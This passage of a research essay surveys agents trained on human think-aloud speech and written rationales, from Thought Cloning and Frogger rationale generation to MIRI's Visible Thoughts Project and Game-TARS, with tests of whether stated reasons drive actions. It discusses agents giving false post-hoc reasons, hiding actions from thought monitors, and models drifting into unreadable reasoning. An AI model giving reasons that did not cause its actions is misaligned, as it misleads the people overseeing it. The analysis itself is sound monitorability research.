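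Even accurate commentary does not always improve an agent's actions. *SimLingo* (2025) presents a driving model that can write a short commentary and then use it as an input when choosing driving actions. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the training commentary came from templates filled in from the simulator's state, with reasons such as a red light or a crossing pedestrian. This is close to Hu and Clune's method, but conditioning on the commentary brought no statistically significant improvement in driving. Perhaps the commentary adds little because the model can already see the red light, whereas a BabyAI agent has to remember a plan through several rooms.

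### Filtering and scale

Hu and Clune expect preprocessing to deal with most of the noise in real commentary, such as "please subscribe to my channel". The captions for MineCLIP, a model that learned to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts, were cleaned with simple rules. Hu and Clune suggest that a rule based on Minecraft vocabulary could remove most off-topic text. A language model could do better by cutting individual remarks or rejecting whole videos with too little useful commentary.

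Filtering should work for requests to subscribe, because they can be recognized from the words alone. But "ore is more common at depth" would pass the filter whether or not it was the player's reason for turning left. To filter out false reasons, developers would have to know why she turned, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need her sentence.

A filter with access to the game could reject false statements, such as "this way is shorter" when the map shows two equal routes. But many post-hoc reasons are true statements that played no part in the choice, and the filter would keep those.

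Hu and Clune's other answer is scale. They cite the language model GPT, the image model CLIP and the Minecraft agent VPT as large models that learned well from messy internet data. Scale helps when errors point in different directions, because they tend to cancel out. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, people share their theories of what makes a person choose something, so they will tend to make the same mistakes when they explain their choices. A model trained on more of these explanations will learn the shared mistakes more firmly.

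### What the loss teaches from each kind of speech

We can use the loss to work out what an agent should learn from jokes, omissions and post-hoc justifications. The derivation below is theoretical and assumes plenty of data, networks that can fit it, and an Action Generator that trains on the recorded thoughts, as in the formula above.

The Action Generator already receives the mission and the observations, but some uncertainty about the person's next action will remain however well it trains. A sentence is useful only if it reduces that uncertainty. The average reduction is the conditional mutual information between the thought and the action, and it limits how much the words can lower the action penalty.

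A joke unrelated to the player's next action doesn't make that action easier to predict. A player who mentions while walking that her cousin once got lost in a real cave would have kept walking anyway. The best Action Generator gives the same probabilities with or without the remark, so it learns to ignore it. The Thought Generator is still penalized for failing to predict the remark, so the trained agent would make similar false remarks about itself, which would have no effect on where it walks.

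*Dyna-Think* (2025) reports a preliminary study in which agents performed worse when trained on long reasoning that included material unrelated to the final action. That reasoning came from a language model, not from streamers, but the finding suggests that agents do not automatically learn to ignore irrelevant words.

When a player leaves something out of her commentary, the agent can still learn the action without the words. If she silently blocks a stream of lava, the recording contains both the lava and her action, so the Action Generator can learn the connection from the observation. The agent then handles lava well but never mentions it, and a monitor that reads its thoughts would get no warning of the action. If what she leaves out isn't on the screen either, such as her irritation after six deaths, the agent can't learn it, and her behaviour will look partly random.

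Post-hoc justification is the most troublesome case. Suppose players keep coming to a fork where both routes are equally long but one is brighter, and they take the brighter route 90% of the time. Just before they turn, they say "left is shorter" or "right is shorter" to match the route they are about to take, and they never mention the light.

Without the sentence, the Action Generator's best prediction gives the brighter route a 90% chance. When the player takes that route, the penalty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. When she doesn't, it is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. With the sentence, the Action Generator can predict her route with certainty, and the penalty falls to zero. The sentence therefore gives about 0.47 bits of information about the action, and training will make the Action Generator rely on it.

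The Thought Generator learns what players say when they see a fork. A brighter left route causes it to generate "left is shorter" 90% of the time, and that sentence causes the Action Generator to turn left.

Two tests give different impressions of this agent. The editing test checks whether changing the agent's written thought changes its action. The agent passes because its words drive its action. For example, when someone replaces "left is shorter" with "right is shorter", the agent turns right.

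In the hidden-cue test, a tester changes a factor that the agent never mentions and sees whether its action changes. For example, the tester might move a light from the left route to the right one without changing either route. If the agent went left 90% of the time before the move and 10% after it, but still says that its chosen route is shorter, then it is following the light and its stated reason is false.

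The editing test can mislead here because it treats the sentence as a unit. All 0.47 bits are in the word "left". The words "is shorter" accompany every choice, so they carry no information about which way the player goes, and the Action Generator doesn't need them any more than it needs the mention of the cousin. Changing "left is shorter" to "left is brighter" should make no difference to the turn. That edit would show that the stated reason doesn't affect the action, but a tester would have to think of trying it.

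Hu and Clune's experiment with the solver's thoughts was in effect a large editing test, and their agent passed it. They did not run a hidden-cue test, which would have found little in BabyAI because the thoughts there were correct by construction.

The gradual switch to the agent's own thoughts complicates the derivation. Late in training, the agent may write "left is shorter" while the recorded player goes right. Its sentence is only a guess from the same screen, so it adds no information about what that player did. With enough of this training, the Action Generator would learn to ignore the thoughts, and the agent would start to fail the editing test as well. The link between thoughts and actions survived in BabyAI, probably because the agent could correctly guess most of the solver's thoughts, which are much more predictable than human speech.

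Developers could check the data for false reasons before training. A single clip can't show that a player was following the light, but with thousands of clips of forks, developers could compare how well light and path length predict the players' turns. This is a hidden-cue test on people. It works only if someone suspects that light matters and has recorded it.

### Agents trained on real commentary

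The closest thing to a test on real players' speech came a year before Thought Cloning, and Clune took part in it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to imitate Minecraft players. In an appendix, they describe fine-tuning it on about 17,000 hours of captioned video, with the players' words as an extra input. They then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and measured what it did in 1,000 five-minute episodes per sentence.

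This is an editing test, which the agent partly passed. It traveled significantly farther when given sentences about exploring or finding water, and it gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. But sentences about flowers and hunting had no clear effect, and Baker and colleagues were not convinced by videos of the agent told to make a house that it was trying to make one.

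The agent failed differently at crafting. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe but the sentence asked for a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. Baker and colleagues think the agent was following what players usually craft next. This fits the derivation above. If the materials nearly determine what a player will make, her words add little information, and the agent learns to rely on the materials.

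The result does not show whether the agent learned from plans or from explanations. Baker and colleagues split the videos into 30-second chunks and attached all of a chunk's words, along with the neighbouring lines, to every frame in it, so a reason that a player gave 20 seconds after a move counted as an input to that move. The agent also never produced words. Baker and colleagues suggested that a future model predict both the player's text and the next action, which is roughly what Thought Cloning does.

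Other developers have used commentary mainly as a label for what is on the screen. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a version of the VPT agent that uses MineCLIP to follow written instructions. A false reason does less damage in such a system, since "I'm chopping this tree because it's lucky" is still a decent label for a video of someone chopping a tree.

### Inner monologues written by other models

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the largest attempt to turn narrated video into thoughts and actions, keeps very little of the original speech. Software detected each click or keystroke in the video images of 39,000 YouTube tutorials on using computers and worked out its details, producing 1.52 million steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote a first-person "inner monologue" for each step.

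GPT-5 received the action, screenshots from before and after it, and the presenter's speech from one minute before the action to one minute after. The prompt specified four to eight sentences in the demonstrator's voice, explaining what "I" want to accomplish and why now. It instructed GPT-5 to treat the speech as "a weak hint for why" and to trust the screenshots if the two disagreed.

By design, GPT-5 writes these monologues after being given what the person did and what happened next, so it never has to choose an action itself. The monologues may still be useful, since a sensible reason for a click can teach an agent when to click. But a developer who reads the trained agent's thoughts is reading an imitation of GPT-5's guesses about a presenter who was speaking to an audience.

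The trained seven-billion-parameter model completed 14.1% of desktop tasks within 20 steps and 15.8% within 50. The same model without the video data completed about 9.3% with either limit. Lu and colleagues did not train a version on the clicks without the monologues, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the monologues.

Better scores would not show whether the words drive the actions. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robot controllers trained on written thoughts improve even if they act without writing any. Learning to produce the thoughts seems to improve their understanding of their surroundings. An agent trained on narrated video could benefit in the same way and still ignore its own narration.

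Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *UI-TARS* that when a model writes a thought for an action it already knows, the thought may fit the action without reflecting the decision that led to it. To avoid this, they have an early version of their agent generate several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action. They keep a thought if the action that follows it matches the recording.

This makes it more likely that the thoughts drive the agent's actions, but it does not make them true. At the fork with the two equal routes, "left is shorter" leads to a left turn, which matches the recorded player's move, so the thought passes the selection. "Left is brighter" would pass too, and the method cannot select it over "left is shorter".

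### Speech collected for training

Researchers can ask people to speak instead of mining old videos. For *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 volunteers to do household tasks while wearing cameras and to say each step before doing it. The dataset has 400 episodes of two to four minutes. Saying the step first rules out explanations invented after the action, although a person can still choose an action and then find a reason for it before moving.

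Liu and colleagues show three descriptions of one task, putting a biscuit box in a fridge. The person speaking during the task says of a door, "Because it blocks my way, I open it with my right hand". A description written afterwards says only that the person opens the door. A model's description of the video adds that the person looked inside the fridge to find a suitable spot for the box. This motive may be correct, but the spoken account doesn't mention it.

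Volunteers practised until they could express their intentions in "complete, understandable sentences", which is closer to what Vygotsky called social speech than to muttering. They also had to introduce at least one "unexpected" obstacle per episode, such as a bag in front of the fridge, and then say that they would move it, so at least some of the replanning in the data is staged.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 1,200 questions and answers built from this material. Its average score on five kinds of multiple-choice question, covering planning, next actions and recognition, rose from 47% to 68%. They did not train the same model on the descriptions written afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the timing of the speech contributed to the gain.

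Players talking to each other are another source. For *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,525 hours of multiplayer Minecraft from 232 people, with voices, mouse movements and key presses aligned to the millisecond. This timing would let researchers separate words spoken before an action from words spoken after it. But the players had an audience of other players and a reason to entertain them, because a language model assessed their social interactions and good ones earned extra time to play alone.

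*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind game-playing agent that learned partly from players who annotated recordings of their own play afterwards. For other data, one person watched the game and gave live instructions while another played. The stated aim was a "tighter causal link between language and action". This method should achieve that, since the player acts because of the instruction, but the data doesn't include the instructor's reasons for giving it.

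ByteDance did train computer-use agents on recorded think-aloud speech in 2025, after language models had refined the transcripts, according to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025).

### Narration as a textbook

An agent can also use speech without imitating the speaker. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, turned 72 chess lessons into a written reference book that a language model consults without any change to its weights. The system quizzes the model on the lessons and rewrites the chapters where it still gets answers wrong. With the book, the model reached a better position out of the opening than the same model without it in 69% of their games.

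It helps that the speaker is addressing an audience. When a chess teacher explains why a move is good, she is making a claim about chess, and the claim is useful even if she chose the move from habit. Her real reasons matter only if the agent starts to present her explanations as its own.

Transcripts are not always enough for this purpose. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025), an agent completed 46.8% of 211 desktop tasks without help and 46.7% with transcripts of relevant tutorials. With structured demonstrations extracted from the same kind of video, it completed 50.3%. In computer tutorials, at least, much of what an agent needs seems to be shown on the screen but not spoken.

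### The missing comparison

None of these projects trained one agent on private speech and an otherwise identical agent on speech for an audience, and it seems no published experiment has. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run. Volunteers could do one set of tasks while thinking aloud and a matched set while narrating for viewers, and researchers could train a copy of the same model on each set. Comparing the agents' success rates would show which kind of speech produces the more capable one. To find out which agent gives its real reasons, researchers would also need to plant cues that people tend to follow without mentioning, like the light at the fork, and then move them.

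## Frogger players who explained each move after making it

Hu and Clune treated invented reasons as a flaw in recorded speech that developers would have to manage. A few years earlier, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and partner universities had deliberately collected explanations given after the fact and trained a network to imitate them. They wanted robots and game characters to be able to tell ordinary people why they had just done something.

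Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, called this AI rationalization, which means explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had done it. Like Nisbett and Wilson, they started from the idea that people sometimes come up with plausible reasons on the spot. Listeners accept these reasons and feel they have learned something about the speaker. They thought machines could communicate in the same way. They later renamed the approach automated rationale generation, partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

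### Ten seconds to explain a move

The researchers used Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then from log to log across a river. In the first study, 12 players talked while they played and then matched their own remarks to their moves. This gave only 225 pairs, so the researchers wrote a grammar that generated more sentences like the players' remarks.

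For the next study, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built a version of the game that collected explanations as people played. After a tutorial, each turn went like this:

1. The player makes one move, and the game pauses for ten seconds, or longer if she needs it.
2. Her microphone turns on, and she explains the move she has just made while software transcribes her words.
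3. She can read the transcript and edit it. If she repeats a move for the same reason, a "redo" button reuses her last explanation.
4. When the game is over, she steps through all her moves with a replay of each, and can edit any explanation again.

Sixty people recruited online produced more than 2,000 explained moves this way, in about 36 minutes each.

The researchers instructed the players to explain each move after making it. They call this a think-aloud protocol, but Ericsson and Simon would class the explanations as Level 3 speech, not as thinking aloud.

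After only ten seconds, players may often have remembered what they had in mind, although the students Russo and colleagues tested misreported their thoughts after an equally short delay. The microphone came on only after the move, so it would not have recorded a player muttering "truck, truck, wait" before hopping. The two rounds of editing gave her further chances to tidy up her reason. With the redo button, she could use one explanation for three hops even if she had hesitated before the third.

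Because of the pause, every explanation belongs to a known move, which isn't true of Let's Play videos. The pause probably also kept out most of the jokes and stories. The explanations are still post-hoc justifications, though some may well be accurate.

### An agent that moves and a network that explains

The agent learned to play by tabular Q-learning, which builds a table with a score, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. The score estimates how much reward the agent will eventually get if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Once trained, the agent looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest score. It received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was enough to play well.

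A separate neural network wrote the explanations, using an encoder-decoder design common in machine translation at the time. The encoder took in a string of symbols representing the board, the frog's position, the lives left and the latest move. The decoder produced a sentence one word at a time. The network learned from the players' explanations what people tend to say after a given move on a given board.

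The whole arrangement fits in two lines:

move: a = the action with the highest Q(w, a)

words: y is drawn from p(y | b, a)

Here w is the agent's window, b is the information about the game that the network receives, and y is the sentence. The first line doesn't contain y, so the sentence cannot affect the move, whereas in Thought Cloning it can. An editing test that replaced the sentence with its opposite, or with unrelated text, would not change the frog's move.

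The second line doesn't contain the Q-values, so the network never receives the numbers that decided the move and can't distinguish one kind of player from another. If a person, a Q-learning agent and a random-number generator all hopped right on the same board, it would explain all three hops the same way.

*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) used language to help Frogger agents learn the game faster. Here, the players gave their rationales after each move, so the rationales could not have influenced the moves they explained.

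Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version received the same window as the agent, while the complete-view version received the whole board, with some squares randomly masked to keep it from learning accidental patterns. For one hop to the right, the focused-view rationale begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and concludes that the frog had to avoid them. The complete-view rationale begins "I moved right to be more centered" and adds that this leaves more time to react to cars from either side.

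One of these rationales describes an escape and the other a precaution, and neither influenced the choice of hop. Another complete-view rationale mentions making sure that "the laws are aligned" before jumping. The speech recogniser had presumably transcribed "logs" as "laws", and the network learned the error.

### What viewers thought of the rationales

In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined they were trapped under a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots make identical moves through a redrawn Frogger course, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only utility values.

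Viewers most often ranked the robot with rationales first and the one with numbers last. So they were least satisfied with the only robot that showed anything of how it chose its moves. Few of them could have made sense of the numbers, so this doesn't mean that people dislike true explanations. But viewers were also responding to the rationalizing robot's manner. One said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another called it "fun and entertaining".

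The first 2019 study had 128 participants in two equal groups, one for each version of the network. Everyone watched five videos of single moves, each with three rationales. One came from the network, one was picked at random from the players' explanations, and one was a player's explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether each rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked human, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent acted as it did.

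The network's rationales beat the random ones on all four ratings and lost to the best human ones. A random rationale is easy to beat, as the researchers acknowledge, because it may be about a log when the frog is in traffic. The comparison still shows that the network's sentences fit the situation. But human players made the moves in the videos and the network was guessing about them, so the ratings can't show that its sentences were true of the agent. Georgia Tech's news release said incorrectly that spectators had watched the AI agent play.

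In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions. They preferred the detailed, complete-view rationales by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 when they imagined a companion robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 when they imagined one that had done something unexpected.

The moves were the same under both styles, so any difference in confidence came from the words. One participant trusted the complete-view agent more "because it thinks about future steps" and considered the other prone to mistakes, though neither had more foresight than the other.

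Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe a further difficulty with the preferred style. They expected complete-view rationales to draw on information "that the algorithm is not considering". For example, a complete-view rationale may cite a truck four squares from the frog, which cannot have influenced the move because the agent's window reaches only three squares in each direction. Ehsan and Riedl write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering". This overstates its accuracy, because sharing the agent's window ensures only that the network mentions things the agent could have used. The network may still mention something that didn't affect the move.

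### What the ratings reward

Judging by their comments, participants gave high ratings to rationales that described the scene correctly, made sense, showed awareness of danger, looked ahead, and sounded like something they might say themselves. One participant asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Rating rationales this way rewards a machine for matching the shared theory of motives that Nisbett and Wilson described.

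Some falsehoods do lower ratings. One participant lost confidence in rationales that mentioned an object that wasn't there. But viewers could check a rationale only against the scene. If two cars were visible and the agent had responded to one of them, a rationale that cited the other would have looked just as good.

Later work suggests that the reasons mattered less to ordinary viewers than the early results implied. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed the three kinds of robot to 96 students taking an AI course and 83 people with no AI background. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. But among people with no AI background, for whom the rationales were meant, friendliness was the only one of five qualities on which it clearly beat the robot that merely announced its moves.

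Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that many participants trusted the worse of two AI responses when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. With 25 people in each group, participants accepted 57.3% of answers that came without an explanation and 66.0% of those that came with an after-the-fact argument in their favour. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is slightly harsh, since they helped a little overall. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 47%.

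### The case for rationales

The researchers never claimed to have recovered the agent's reasons. Their 2019 paper says that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent". An earlier workshop version, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues), omits "necessarily".

They value rationales for other reasons: a network can produce them while the game is running, people with no training can understand them, and their humanlike language may build rapport. They add that anyone who needs a deeper or more technical explanation may have to supplement the rationales with other methods.

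Publicity for the work did not always include the caveat. Georgia Tech's news release described an agent whose explanations "convey the motivations behind its actions" and would inspire trust. Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* was more careful than its headline. It reported Riedl's explanation that the system predicts how humans would describe its situation, and pointed out that the agent is not looking forward to anything when it produces text about looking forward to a "hopping spot". It still concluded that "we now get some idea about how a machine thinks".

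The defence seems right for a computer-controlled teammate in a game, which was the intended use in the workshop paper. Players want a companion they can understand and enjoy, and nobody is harmed if the reasons it gives are made up. Rationales could also teach a beginner to watch for trucks, since that advice is good whatever actually caused the agent to move the frog.

Rationales can even be right about the agent. Good players and good agents both have to avoid cars, so the reason a person would give will often match what gave the agent's move the highest score. The match is least reliable when the agent does something a sensible person wouldn't. If an error in the Q-table sends the frog left for no good reason, the network will probably still mention a car or a log and make the error look deliberate, because it learned from people who nearly always gave sensible reasons.

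This is a serious problem because, in both main papers, the researchers justify explanations partly on the grounds that they help an operator understand what led to a failure and decide what to do about it. A participant who preferred the detailed rationales hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but there was no reasoning there to fix. Changing the rationale network would change the explanation of the agent's next mistake without preventing the mistake.

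For this agent, an engineer could check a stated reason without asking anyone to rate it. If the stated reason for moving right is the cars on the left, she can remove those cars from the window and look up the new scores. If "right" still has the highest score, the cars were not needed for the move. The check works only if the agent met the altered situation often enough in training for its scores to be reliable.

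Ehsan and Riedl moved partly toward this kind of checking. In 2020 they asked whether explanations should always nudge people to accept what a system does or should sometimes invite scepticism. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), they warned that explanations can create misplaced trust even when nobody intends to deceive, and suggested prompting users with what-if scenarios.

Large language models now generate explanations of agents' actions, as the Frogger network did, and researchers still mostly judge these explanations by human studies or by asking another model. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, instead calculated exact facts about seven small environments, such as which action is best and whether a position is a dead end, then tested whether three models could identify them. The best model passed 85% of the tests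 and a mid-sized one passed 70%, while the smallest did worse than random guessing. An explainer that gets such facts wrong can't reliably explain any agent's choices, but one that gets them all right could still give the wrong reason for a move, such as attributing a hop to the wrong car.

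## The Visible Thoughts Project and its paid authors

The Frogger researchers collected explanations of moves that players had already made, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted thoughts written before the actions they led to. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, offering $1.2 million for interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them. MIRI hypothesized that people would find language models easier to understand if the models learned to produce such thoughts as they worked.

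Nobody had to record anyone speaking. Authors wrote the thoughts to order, and MIRI paid for the ones it liked.

### One step of a story

The stories imitate AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model replies with what happens next. The model fills the role of the dungeon master, the person who invents the world and runs the plot in a role-playing game. MIRI asked authors to write both sides of such a game and to add the dungeon master's thoughts, which the system's operators could read but players could not.

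A story, called a run, would have about 1,000 steps. Each step would contain about 250 words of thought, a passage of about 50 words for the player to read (the "prompt"), and the player's reply of 2 to 20 words. That makes about 300,000 words per run, or roughly two months' work for a skilled author. MIRI offered $20,000 each for the first 10 runs and $1 million for a further 100, which it expected to take about 20 years of authors' time.

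Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, chose fiction because language models were already good at English prose and because an unusually introspective author can probably explain why she writes the next paragraph the way she does.

Authors had to separate two kinds of thought, which MIRI named after the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watsonian thoughts are about events inside the fictional world, and Doylist thoughts are about the story as a piece of fiction. In MIRI's example, Holmes and Watson meet the thief in an alley. Watson would say this happened because the thief was coming back from the pub, while Conan Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue. Authors also marked facts to remember, and could mark moments when the dungeon master noticed that the plot had no obvious way forward.

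MIRI published two sample steps set in a magical academy under attack by zombies. In the first, the player's character goes to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, and hears a distant shout. The player asks what it was. The second begins with about 170 words of thought, which lead to 26 words for the player to read. Lior says it sounded like Morven, a first-year Fire mage, and hopes Morven isn't about to set the Academy on fire when they have only just arrived.

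| What the dungeon master thinks | What it does to Lior's reply |
|---|---|
| Lior arrived earlier and has met the other students | He can recognise the voice |
| The shout came from Morven, an aggressive Fire mage | He names Morven and mentions the magic |
| Morven has found a zombie and will attack it with fire, out of sight | Nothing yet |
| Lior doesn't know about the zombie | He doesn't mention it |
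| Lior will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire | He says so |
| Lior is on good terms with the player's character | He speaks openly |
| The shout is there to introduce the premise of the story | Nothing that the player can see |

The player then asks whether they should go and look or if that is too dangerous. The dungeon master notes in a short thought that the character is talking to Lior, and restates the question as part of the story.

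Most of these thoughts plainly shape the reply. They also can't be false reasons in the way that "left is shorter" was for the player at the fork, because a statement like "Morven is a Fire mage" becomes true when the author writes it. Doylist thoughts can be false reasons. An author who writes that the shout introduces the premise is making a claim about her own motive, and she may really have put it there because zombie stories often start with a shout.

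### Constructing the story or explaining it

According to the announcement, visible thoughts were "meant to play an active role in constructing the output", and MIRI distinguished them from thoughts that explain what happened. In the training plan, one mode of a large model such as GPT-3 would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far. Another would take the story and that thought and learn to predict the passage the player reads. Hu and Clune later divided the work between their two networks in almost the same way.

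MIRI planned to check the connection with the editing test, by changing the thoughts and seeing whether the story changed sensibly. For example, if an operator replaced Lior's worry with a belief that Morven was only showing off, a model that used its thoughts might have Lior laugh. MIRI also hoped that an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict what would happen next, and sometimes to explain why something had happened.

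A false reason could pass these checks, as with the player at the fork. If authors pick Fire mages because they like them but write that the plot needs somebody reckless, only a hidden-cue test would show that the trained model had learned the wrong reason, and the announcement doesn't propose one.

MIRI didn't keep strictly to its own distinction either. Later in the same announcement, Soares describes the goal as models "producing explanations for their behavior", and leaves open how they would do this internally. MIRI also instructed its authors to "showcase" the dungeon master's thoughts so that a reader can understand the choices. A recruitment notice in *Open Thread 262*, on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, called for stories "with careful explanations". Someone who heard of the project there would have started with the idea MIRI was trying to avoid.

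### Objections in the comments

People who commented on the announcement soon asked whether the thoughts would reveal how a model produced the story. One argued that they might not, because the model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms. Another replied that it might depend on the order, because a model that writes the thought first produces the story in light of it, while a thought written after the text is essentially a rationalization.

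MIRI's format puts most of the thoughts before the prompt, and the notes after it mainly record new facts. In an example from MIRI's instructions, the dungeon master first decides only that a magical creature will appear, makes it a centaur in the prompt, and then notes that there are centaurs in the forest. MIRI tells dungeon masters that they needn't justify every detail. This is sensible, because an author asked why they chose a centaur would probably have given a reason even if they hadn't had one.

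But authors may not have thought of things in the order they appear on the page. One commenter worried that authors would think of the passage first and then write thoughts to fit it, and suggested having one person write the thoughts and another the next passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had the final say on which runs to accept, had already done something like this on a longer sample run, taking turns with a coauthor so that neither wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it. They noticed immediately when a thought left too much undecided.

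When the person writing the prompt has to work from someone else's notes, the notes help to construct the text. This doesn't show that the notes give the first writer's reasons for wanting the story to go that way. MIRI's instructions for paid authors, however, allow one person to write an entire run.

When someone suggested saving money by annotating existing books, a person who had tried annotating finished text replied that it was much harder than having thoughts, writing them down and then writing the resulting prompt. If most authors find the same, they have little reason to write the prompt first and pretend otherwise. But another commenter, who had attempted a short run and followed the authors' discussions, got the impression that they were recording the thoughts after the fact, even though MIRI wanted the thoughts to come first.

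The same commenter thought that the accepted examples mostly stated common sense that the language models of the time lacked. The published sample has at least one such thought, a note that other people in the dining hall will also have heard the shout. GPT-3 might need this spelled out, though a human dungeon master hardly would.

Another worry was that readers would mistake the thoughts for a description of the model's computation. For instance, a model might write sensible notes about physics and lead people to credit it with understanding it lacked. The reply was that training should make the thoughts part of how the model produces the story, and that changing the thoughts would show whether it had. That answers whether the thoughts affect the story, but readers could still be misled about why the model wrote them.

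One commenter doubted that people could tell real thoughts from invented ones and proposed a test. MIRI could hide the thoughts in a finished run, have another team write new ones, and reward that team if evaluators mistook its versions for the originals. If the evaluators couldn't tell the difference, MIRI's reviewers probably couldn't either. The test would have been cheap compared with a $1.2 million dataset, but MIRI doesn't seem to have tried it.

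Other people suggested using speech. One proposed the commentary from Let's Play videos, and another proposed recording game masters as they thought aloud, "possibly with an audience". The second commenter pointed out that game masters plan a lot in advance, run many turns with little thought and think hard at critical moments, whereas MIRI asked for thoughts at every step. Someone who tried MIRI's format found that choosing the right brackets for each thought interrupted the writing.

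### Ten dollars a step

In January 2022 MIRI announced the first partial run that met its quality bar. It was 266 steps long and earned its author $5,320, at $20 a step. From March 2023 the rate for new runs was $10 a step.

By then applicants went through a trial. MIRI paid $100 for six to eight steps and a short outline of the story. If the reviewers liked these, it paid $50 for five more steps. During this second batch, the reviewers helped each author work out exactly what to change "to get the green light". Successful applicants got a contract.

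At about 300 words a step, $10 comes to a little over three cents a word. An author who wrote 15 words a minute, the speed one commenter assumed, would earn $30 an hour. But an author who stopped for an hour to work out a hard turn in the plot would still get only $10 for that step.

Under these terms, an author would probably write orderly thoughts of fairly even length, in complete sentences, with few dead ends. A dead end takes time and earns nothing extra, and a reviewer might mistake it for poor work. The reviewer can judge whether the thoughts are clear and lead sensibly to the prompt, but can't see whether the author improved them after finishing the prompt. MIRI published no drafts or timings that would show how often authors made such revisions, so the prediction is based only on the incentives.

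The published sample already reads like speech for an audience. "Lior knows Morven is a Fire mage" names both people, although the author had introduced Morven only a few lines earlier. A person thinking privately would hardly bother to name them. In Vygotsky's terms this is social speech, more like the explanation of 24 times 36 than the muttering.

In the longer sample, the authors deliberately wrote some nonsense like AI Dungeon's, so that the player could object with a special command, "Yo be real", and the dungeon master could recover. A commenter pointed out that a model trained on these passages would also learn to make the mistakes.

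Full sentences may still be better training data than muttering. Models of the GPT-3 generation could take in only about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a written note that Morven is a Fire mage could keep the story consistent long after the original scene no longer fit. A tidied thought might also predict the prompt better than the original thought, because the author who tidies it knows what the prompt says. So the payment scheme could have produced a model that told coherent stories and passed the editing test, but had learned the reasons that authors thought a reviewer would accept.

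### How the project ended

MIRI stopped recruiting writers on October 12, 2023. Its notice that the project had closed is dated May 31, 2024 on the announcement but May 31, 2023 on the page for authors. The 2023 date must be an error, because that notice appears below the one from October 2023, and MIRI would have had no recruitment to suspend in October if it had closed the project in May. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on May 14, confirms the later year by reporting that MIRI "is shutting down" the project.

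MIRI had always thought of the project as a long shot. It hoped to get a useful dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it without much supervision. According to MIRI, neither happened, and the field had moved on. A dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later.

There seems to be no published model trained on the data, and the newsletter doesn't mention one. A member of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, had offered in the comments to train the models for free, but the authors never finished a dataset of the planned size.

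Meanwhile, researchers had found that they could get a chain of thought from a language model just by prompting it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this also moves more of the relevant computation into words. MIRI first tried to run the project in private, in mid-2021, because Soares thought that training on thoughts might make models more capable.

The reasoning models that followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, did not depend on a collection of dungeon masters' written thoughts. Developers trained them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, such as a correct answer. The model can earn that reward even if its reasoning makes no sense to a reader. The essay *o1 is a bad idea* warns that a model trained this way could in principle develop its own internal language because doing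 so helps it earn reward. People would then lose even the limited view of its thinking that they get from reading its English.

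## Game-TARS and the editing of recorded speech

Reasoning models were developed without MIRI's paid authors, but ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, still wanted examples of human thought, so it recorded players talking as they played. *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that the company trained partly on these recordings. The agent sees the screen, plays with the keyboard and mouse, and sometimes writes a thought before it acts. This seems to be the largest published attempt to train an agent on recorded speech. ByteDance edited the speech heavily before using it.

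### Why the players spoke during the game

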